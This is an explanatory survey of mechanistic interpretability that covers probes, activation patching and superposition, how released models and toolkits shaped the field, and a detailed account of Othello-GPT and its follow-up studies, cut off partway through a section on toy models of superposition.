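# How released toy models and probing toolkits have shaped interpretability research

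## What was released, and the terms needed to follow it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and afterwards nobody can say what a given weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

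Much of this research uses a fairly small set of published models, datasets, code libraries, and "dictionaries" that translate a model's internal numbers into something closer to concepts. Here, "released artifact" means any of these that outsiders can download and run. Everyone who downloads GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, gets the same weights, so researchers can easily check each other's work. But they may also learn much more about GPT-2 than about language models in general.

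### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all the models are transformers, a design from 2017 that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. This vector may be hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

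The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors. The update has two sources.

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions. At the last position in the prompt, the word "of", the residual stream starts out with nothing in it about the Colosseum, so some head has to bring that information across or the model cannot answer. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the quantity

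$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where the $a_{ij}$ are weights that sum to one and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed in training. The weights settle where the information comes from and the matrix settles what gets copied. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are completely separable, which is why people who study heads usually ask about them one at a time.

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) supply the rest of the update, working on one position at a time. One can think of each of an MLP's many neurons as a pattern paired with a vector. The better the residual stream matches the pattern, the more of the vector the neuron adds. A neuron that responds to "Colosseum" might add a vector that makes "Rome" and "Italy" more likely.

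After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since everything reached the final vector by addition, the scores split up the same way, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out. With $x_0$ for the starting vector at the last position, $h_k$ for what head $k$ adds there and $m_l$ for what the MLP in layer $l$ adds,

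$$\text{scores} = x_0 W_U + \sum_k h_k W_U + \sum_l m_l W_U$$

So a researcher can calculate how many points a single head contributed to "Rome" over "Paris". The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that one can treat as constant for a given input. The sum covers only direct contributions. If a head in an early layer matters because a later MLP responds to its output, the sum leaves out that indirect effect, and finding it takes experiments.

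### Probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, such as the residual stream at some layer and position or the output of one attention head. They vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same.

The crudest way to read an activation is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding at a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. For the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower", "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

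A probe is more systematic. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand landmarks, saves the model's activations at the end of each name, and trains a small classifier to predict the country from them, without changing the model. If the classifier does well on landmarks outside its training set, the activations contain the country in readable form. The test landmarks must be new to the classifier because it could otherwise succeed by memorising names. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, took the same precaution when they probed for verb tense, ensuring that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. A more powerful classifier can detect information encoded in more complex ways, but it may compute part of the answer itself, and the researcher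 may then wrongly credit that computation to the model.

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. For that one needs an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run. The simplest is ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Patching is more precise, and on the running example it goes like this:

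1. Run the model on the prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt about the Colosseum, but at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 vector from "Tower" into the Colosseum run, and the model answered "Paris".

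The components that patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by varying the Colosseum prompt. Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the components that track which landmark is named. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum finds where the model represents the language, and patching from "in the country of" finds what determines whether the answer is a city or a country. Patching misses components that matter equally in both prompts.

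The direction of patching also matters. Suppose the model outputs "Rome" only when two earlier components both carry information about the Colosseum. Copying just one of their activations into the Eiffel Tower run then does nothing, because the other component still carries the wrong landmark, but copying either Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run spoils the answer. If either component is enough by itself, the results are reversed. Patching into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce "Rome", and patching into the Colosseum run tests whether it is necessary, so a researcher who tries only one direction can miss part of the mechanism.

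### Circuits, superposition and seeds

If enough such experiments agree, a researcher may propose a circuit, which is a set of components that carry out one behaviour together. An invented example for the Colosseum prompt is a circuit with some early MLPs that add facts about the landmark at its own position, a head that copies the location to the end of the prompt, and a later MLP that boosts "Rome". Real circuits are messier. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that patching usually shows that a set of components is enough for the behaviour on the prompts tested. It seldom shows that the set is the smallest one, and it doesn't guarantee that the set is enough on other prompts.

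One would like the parts of a circuit to have simple meanings, and neurons mostly don't. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is something like "this place is in Italy", represented as a direction in the space of activations. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are *nearly* perpendicular. The price is interference. If an activation is a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ of unit-length feature directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, then measuring feature $j$ by projecting onto its direction gives

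$$\phi_j \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \ne j} \alpha_i\, (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

The second term is noise from the other features, which stays small as long as few of them are active at once. For large language models this is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify it as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, since neurons could respond to several things for other reasons.

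Superposition is the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to compute a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations.

The last term is the seed, the random starting point of a training run. Two seeds give two models from the same recipe, and they may answer "Rome" equally well while differing inside. The recipe doesn't determine which head carries information about the landmark from one token to another, or which direction stands for Italy. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A claim such as "head 7 in layer 10 moves the location" is therefore about one set of weights.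 It may not hold even earlier in the same run, because a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, may lack a component that the finished model has.

### Why text is not enough

A commercial chat service shows the user only text. Lincroft and colleagues describe the hidden computation, in which the model makes a prediction at every position of the input and then runs again for each new token. Text is still enough for plenty of research, such as asking the model about ten thousand landmarks and counting its errors. Such tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't show that it lacks one, and they reveal little about how it arrived at an answer such as "Rome". Probing requires access to the activations, patching requires a way to overwrite them during a run, and splitting the scores by component requires the weights. Studying when a circuit formed also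 requires checkpoints, which most developers of open models do not publish.

Researchers can have different degrees of access to a model. Before OpenAI published the full-size GPT-2, it let four research organisations analyse the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service, runs large open models on its own machines and lets outside researchers intervene on them remotely. These researchers no longer need to own the hardware, though someone must still have published the model's weights.

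Released models also spare researchers the expense of training their own. When Google released BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, predicted that most language researchers who used it would never need to train their own from scratch. Adapting the published model to a new task took a few hours or less. Availability also influenced which models researchers studied. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed four models and said they chose them because the weights and code were available.

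### The main releases

- **March 2018:** *SentEval* (2018), a toolkit for evaluating the vectors that models produce for sentences.
- **May 2018:** ten probing tasks, with data and tools, from Conneau and colleagues.
- **November 2018:** BERT, with code and trained weights, from Google.
- **February to November 2019:** GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four stages, from 124 million parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion.
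- **May 2019:** the edge probing suite of Tenney and colleagues, which tests for grammatical and semantic relations between parts of a sentence.
- **August 2022:** TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's code library for saving and editing activations; version 3.0, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced in April 2026, supports about 9,000 models.
- **October 2022:** Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello.
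- **April 2023:** Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training, from the non-profit group EleutherAI.
- **From 2024:** open transcoders, for GPT-2 small and later for other small open models.
- **July 2024:** Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.
- **December 2025:** Gemma Scope 2, SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

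### Three questions about dependence

Popularity is a poor guide to how much a finding owes to a release. Three questions do better.

Without the release of a large model, researchers usually could not have done the same study at similar cost. They usually could have if the network trains in an afternoon, but releasing it lets everyone study the same network. GPT-2 falls somewhere between these cases. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, so similar models would have existed without the release. But their weights would have differed, and it would have been hard for one group to check a circuit that another had found.

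Another test of dependence is whether all the evidence comes from one artifact. Evidence from a single model can still be valuable. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) defends studying one model by analogy with neuroscience, where decades of work with one patient, H.M., revealed what the hippocampus does for memory. It argues that single cases generate hypotheses and group studies test how general they are. The analogy is partly fair, but H.M. was interesting because of an unusual lesion, while researchers often pick a model because it is easy to download. Tenney and colleagues depended heavily on releases by the cost test but much less by this one, because their four models differed in design and training data.

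Replication means repeating an analysis on the same weights, which catches mistakes in the analysis. A finding generalises if it also holds in a different model. The mildest test of this uses the same model trained with a new random seed, and a harder one uses a model of another size or from another developer.

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Elhage and colleagues described them in December 2021 in two-layer, attention-only transformers, which they built at Anthropic to be as simple as possible. Biecek and colleagues write of induction heads as a discovery made in GPT-2, but the discovery did not require that model. Finding the heads in GPT-2 bears on whether they generalise.

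## Othello-GPT and other game-trained transformers

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on moves from the board game Othello to study what a network learns when it is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. It might learn only surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, or it might learn a world model, meaning an internal representation of whatever produces the sequence. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a sentence. In Othello, a short program can compute the exact board from the moves so far.

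Li and colleagues published Othello-GPT's weights, games and code. Researchers were still writing about the model in November 2026, when *From States to Dynamics* examined how to detect rule violations in it. The original work's main conclusion has held up, but its account of how the network represents the board has not.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so the colour of a disc late in the game may depend on much of the game's history.

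### Finding a board in the activations

The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. The tokens don't encode where the squares are, so the network has to learn that C4 and B4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between strong human players, keeping the rest for testing.

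On unseen games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for the untrained network. Memorising game records can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues retrained the network on 20 million games that never opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on new sequences was still only 0.02%. They concede that some of the board positions in those sequences had probably appeared in training, but the network could only have memorised those positions if it already represented boards.

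To look for the board directly, they then trained a probe for each square to predict "black", "white" or "empty" from the residual stream at the latest move. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, and it was about 27% on an untrained copy of the network, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error of 1.7% at the best layer compared with 26.2% on the untrained copy.

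The untrained copy of Othello-GPT serves as a control because a probe with a hidden layer can do some computation itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about earlier moves. If the probe could work out the board from that information alone, it would also have succeeded on the untrained network, but it did not. The probe may still do the last part of the calculation.

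To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took an activation $x$, chose a new board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single disc, and repeatedly applied

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activation moves. They made the edit at a middle layer and again at every later one, since attention would otherwise bring back information about the original position.

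If the network uses its internal representation of the board, editing that representation to $B'$ should make its predictions fit the rules on $B'$. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, counting as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. Scored against $B'$, the predictions averaged 2.23 errors per case before the edit and 0.22 after it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach $B'$, errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Statistics about move sequences seem unlikely to explain this second result, since no sequence produces those positions.

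The same edits show which squares a prediction depends on. In the model trained on random games, the prediction of a move depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, which is consistent with training on games whose players were trying to win.

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way" because only the probes with a hidden layer had worked. That would have conflicted with a common assumption in mechanistic interpretability, that networks store features as directions. Neither linear probes nor sparse autoencoders would detect a feature that no direction captures.

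### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the published weights of the random-games version to show that a linear probe can read the board. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer. For "black", "white" or "empty", a linear probe was right 75% of the time and a probe with a hidden layer 98.7%.

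The two descriptions are equivalent to anyone who knows whose turn it is, so it may seem odd that a linear probe can read only one of them. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours. Let $t$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Then the colour $c$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is

$$c = m \cdot t$$

My disc is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and yours is the other way round. Now suppose a linear probe computes $am + bt + k$ from these two features and answers "black" when the result is positive. To get the two black cases right it needs

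$$a + b + k > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + k > 0$$

and for the two white cases

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + k < 0$$

Adding the first pair gives $k > 0$ and adding the second gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights works, however much data the probe is trained on.

After $n$ moves the board holds $n + 4$ discs, so about 53% of the squares are occupied on average over a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right on $47 + 26.5$, or about 74%, of squares. The linear black-or-white probe was right on 75%, so it had apparently learned next to nothing about colour.

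A hidden layer removes the obstacle, because $c = |m + t| - 1$, and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. So the original probe was probably reading "mine" and "whose turn" from the network and multiplying them, and Li and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the network. In hindsight, the network's encoding is the natural one, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once.

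The linear version also makes editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient procedure with a single addition at each layer,

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for the state they wanted, for instance "this square is mine". Over 1,000 cases this left 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. (In place of 0.12 and 2.72, Li and colleagues' paper has 0.22 and 2.23, but Kenneth Li also used 0.12 in an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023).)

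Chris Olah, a co-author of the transformer-circuits work at Anthropic, had predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

Nanda got the core results in about twenty hours of work, which would have been difficult without the published weights and data. Several groups have since trained similar networks of their own, so the release mattered less for saving the work of training than for letting Nanda study the same network. If Nanda had found a linear representation of the board in a newly trained model, the random seed could have explained the difference from the earlier result. Because the weights were identical, the difference had to come from the analysis.

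Later tests of the released model agree with the correction. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and used them to make near-perfect edits. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of a probe's accuracy reflects real tracking of the game, using a board on which discs never flip as the baseline. The linear mine-or-yours probe covered 92% of the distance from this baseline to the best possible score. The paper also found 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions, or 0.06%, compared with the original 0.01%. The rate rose to 1.33% right after a player had to pass. The input doesn't mark passes, so after a pass, counting moves no longer shows whose turn it is.

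### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT must compute the board in a more parallel way than a person following called-out moves, who updates it one move at a time. Each layer can read only what earlier layers produced at previous positions, so once a layer finishes the board after move 29, only later layers can use it to compute the board after move 30. Eight layers are too few for dozens of these sequential updates. Researchers have worked out parts of the method the network uses instead.

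Empty squares are easy to track because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to later positions. The vector a head writes for a played square points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. A probe for empty versus occupied squares has 76.8% accuracy before these heads run and 98.9% after. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine-and-yours encoding.

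The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction representing one disc's flip, the network mostly predicted moves as if the flip had not happened, and errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486 per case.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. Researchers who reverse-engineered the released model in 2024 concluded that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are usually right. One rule, roughly, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the network then needs a few more layers for other rules to outweigh the mistake.

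They found something similar in how the model gets from the board state to legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the middle and late layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron detecting the patterns for one particular move. They could not rule out a compact general algorithm running alongside the rules, but they saw no sign of one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such neurons, using decision trees to describe what each one responds to.

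The heuristics found in Othello-GPT don't quite refute the claim that it has a world model, since most of them compute the board state or read from it. But they are evidence against the idea that the network learned anything like the short program a person would write, and they may explain why it still occasionally predicts an illegal move after training on 20 million games.

Nanda and colleagues themselves reported a more direct challenge to the idea that the network first computes the board and then the legal moves. If it did, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, they compared the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the logit lens gave exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. The effect remained when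 they relaxed the test to 90% of the squares, or to just the squares that make each move legal.

The network still uses the board late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut that ignores much of the board could do well. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from the second half of games, the errors still fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They guess that several circuits run at once, or that later layers use the board to refine a quick early answer.

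### Other networks and other rules

These findings all concern one set of weights. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the two collections of Othello games that Li and colleagues had released. When trained on the full collection of random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time.

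GPT-2 trained from scratch had an error rate of 49.2% after 2,000 random games, 13.6% after 200,000 and 10.4% after two million. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help much and often made results worse. After training on the full set of human games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 5.6% when it started from random weights and 13.6% when it started from weights trained on language. Predicting two legal moves in a row was harder for all the models, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even after the full set of random games.

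Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They borrowed a technique for matching the word vectors of two languages and learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. They report accuracies of up to 99%, even without matched examples to learn from, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier papers had. That claim seems too strong, because all these networks predict nearly the same legal moves and the final layer produces the prediction, so their final layers would likely align whether or not the networks represent a board. The study does show that very different transformers can learn the game, but the edits are still better evidence that a network *uses* a board.

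Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, kept the original architecture and varied the game. They trained networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each, to see whether a network would keep separate boards. Besides ordinary Othello they used three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** a move flips only the two discs at the ends of the trapped line.
- **DelFlank:** trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour.
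- **Iago:** the rules are ordinary, but a scrambled vocabulary changes which token stands for which square.

The networks mostly used the same internal representation of the board for both games. Editing a position in one game with a vector from the other game's probe worked almost as well as using the first game's own probe. For ordinary Othello and Iago, the two sets of probe directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, but a rotation raises it to 0.98, so the network had learned the same structure twice, in two orientations. The same procedure raises the similarity for random directions only to 0.68.

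A shared board representation causes problems when the same moves lead to different positions under the two sets of rules, as often happens with ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that handles these cases. An MLP in layer 4 marks the squares whose contents differ between the two games, and one attention head in layer 5, followed by that layer's MLP, passes the information on.

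They tested the circuit on openings that fit both games, comparing only moves that are legal in one game and illegal in the other. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello had 48% of the probability before any intervention. Pushing the circuit's activations in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1%. Pushing the activations of another head in the same layer had no such effect.

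The mixture with DelFlank gave a different result. Long openings that fit both games are extremely rare in it, about 19 in 20 million by move 10. On these openings, the network represented the game as ordinary Othello. Probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network tracked both possible boards only where training had made this useful.

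Chawla and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. The sharing of boards appeared in several mixtures, so it probably doesn't depend on that seed, though which head in layer 5 does the routing may well depend on it.

### When a readable board is not an editable one

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found that whether a transformer trained on a well-defined world develops an editable copy of that world's state depends heavily on the world. They trained the same 25-million-parameter architecture on several versions of Othello and on Rayworld, an environment of their own. In Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer sees them only as a row of 128 pixels. The network has to predict the next row.

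They measured how well a linear probe reads the true state by the share of a trivial guesser's error that the probe removes. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw observations. They then edited the state in two ways. The first changed the activation along the probe's directions, much as Nanda and colleagues had. The second replaced the activation with the output of an "inverse map", a small network that learns to produce an activation from a given state. They scored both methods from −1, when the model's output still fits the old state, to +1, when it fits the new one.

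| World | Probe on raw observations | Probe on trained network | Edit along probe | Edit by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Play next to own disc, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Play next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

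The fourth row is the most striking because the probe recovers the board perfectly but the edits have no effect. Without flips, ordinary placement fills the same checkerboard in every game, so each square can only hold one colour. A network that represents which squares are occupied doesn't need to represent colour separately, and information that a disc has "changed" colour is useless to it. The probe succeeds because the list of moves already contains the board state, and it succeeds equally well on an untrained network.

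The third row is harder to explain, because colour affects which moves are legal in that game, yet neither method could edit the board reliably. The inverse map did work, with a score of +0.86, when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to a single point in the game. So the board can be edited in that variant, but one map can't do it reliably for every move number.

In Rayworld, the probe could decode the discs' positions, but pushing activations along its directions did not move the discs. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the network never forms a single representation of these positions. It seems to shift the recent rows of pixels along and gradually refine them into the next row, and the inverse map works by writing in a partly refined version of that row.

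They explain this by proposing that a network learns the smallest summary of the past that is enough for good predictions. In ordinary Othello that summary is close to the whole board, while in the simpler games and in Rayworld it is less than the full state. They tested the idea by rendering each Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint, which the network received only after it had formed its summary. In a version with eight rays, this change improved edits along the linear probe from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network could access the history after receiving the viewpoint, as the explanation predicts.

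Brodjian and colleagues retrained every variant from several seeds, and the scores of the successful editing methods barely changed. This is good evidence that the original result does not depend on the released weights, though it does seem to depend on the choice of Othello. Li and colleagues chose the game because it is simpler than chess but too large to memorise. Its rules also happen to make it useful for a model to learn a full, editable representation of the board. With a slightly simpler game, they would have found a representation that they could read but not edit.

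Network size also matters. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a linear representation of the board appears even in an Othello transformer with one layer and one attention head. But Brodjian and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hazineh and colleagues in which probes could read the board accurately from shallow Othello models, yet editing the representation had little effect.

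Chess models give some independent support. Li and colleagues took their idea from Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained a language model on chess transcripts in 2021 and inferred from its moves that it was tracking the board, without looking for a representation of the board inside it. Adam Karvonen looked for one in his 2024 Chess-GPT study. Brodjian and colleagues report that edits like Nanda's made a chess-trained network produce moves that were legal on the altered board. Because the true board state is known, researchers also use chess and Othello models to score sparse autoencoders.

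The network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, receives the board as input, so recovering the board from its activations would be unsurprising. Researchers who studied it in 2024 looked for signs of planning instead and found evidence that it represents later moves in the line it expects to play.

### From a board to "understanding"

The best-known argument from Othello-GPT to language models in general comes from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023). Ng grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. He argues that Othello-GPT built a world model from moves alone, that large language models trained on human text very probably build world models too, and that these world models are complex enough to say the systems understand the world to some extent.

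Whether the first step holds depends on what a world model is, and three of the original researchers later tried to pin that down. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the idea behind probes. A network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its activations into a simplified description of the world. Since that alone would let in trivial cases, they add conditions:

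- The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function gets the same description from the raw input.
- It is *emergent* only if no simple function gets it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines at least some aspect of what the network outputs.

Othello-GPT does well by these standards, partly because of work that came after the original paper. The mine-or-yours probe shows that a simple function can read the board from the network. Probes on the network do clearly better than probes on the raw moves, so the network has learned the board. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so the board would be hard to read from the output. The edits show that the board representation affects the network's output. In the games without flips, by contrast, the board can be read perfectly even though it isn't learned at all.

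Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also accept that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", so that its representation of the board explains only part of its behaviour. Ng goes further than the evidence in describing a network that discovered both the board and a specific set of rules. The experiments establish that the network represents the board, but the rules they show are a large set of partial ones.

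The case for extending these findings to language models trained on text is weaker. Othello-GPT learned from 20 million error-free games in which every legal move was equally likely and the moves fully determined the board state. Text has none of these properties. Even within Othello, probes recovered the board less accurately from the version trained on human games, with a best error of 9.4% against 1.7%, though that version also had far fewer games to learn from. Brodjian and colleagues' results also suggest that good predictions don't guarantee an editable world model.

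It is also harder to show that a model trained on text has learned a world model. Researchers have found that language models' activations linearly encode the locations of places. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear information about geography, so the map may have been in the data. Researchers can calculate how much a probe can recover from the raw moves alone in Othello, but nobody has an equally clean baseline for a large language model.

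Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model, which some critics had argued was impossible in principle. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in models trained on text, which has to be studied in those models.

Kenneth Li was more careful than many readers about whether Othello-GPT understands the game. In an essay in The Gradient, Li compares the network to a crow that hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. Someone then finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow has a representation of the game that people can read and control, but explicitly declines to say whether it understands anything.

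*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a good example of a model that tracks a changing state of affairs, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cites it as a system with an internal model of its subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the best-known case of its kind. It also notes that the original nonlinear probes may have computed the board state themselves, a concern that the success of linear probes largely removes.

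In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) replies to Ng without disputing that the board is real or that the network uses it. Wu argues that using a map and making one are separate abilities, so evidence of the first does not establish the second. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, and so give identical answers to every question about that map. Yet if both were given a full set of reports about a different network of paths, one might build a new map while the other kept using the old one. No number of questions about the first map could have revealed this difference.

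The edits show that Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board and uses it, but not whether the trained network could learn the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the representation, but the training process is no longer running when someone uses the finished model. Wu thinks Ng is right if "understanding" means having and using such a representation, but that Ng would need further evidence if it also means being able to learn new ones.

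Keyon Vafa and colleagues have tested whether predictive models can apply what they have learned in one domain to a slightly different one. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the answer in the examples they studied was "not so much".

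## Tiny networks trained on arithmetic and synthetic features

Some of the most influential networks in interpretability are far smaller than Othello-GPT, and anyone with a laptop can train one in minutes. Downloading the weights saves little work, so researchers mostly release code and a training recipe, and outsiders check results by training new networks. These networks are attractive because a person might understand one completely, which no one has managed with a large model.

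### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is hard to confirm in a language model because nobody has a list of the model's true features to count and compare with its number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks on synthetic features they defined themselves.

The input to their network is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature, such as "this text mentions Martin Luther King". Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

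$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the smaller space, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ says how important feature $i$ is.

If one leaves out the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Its loss then behaves roughly like

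$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

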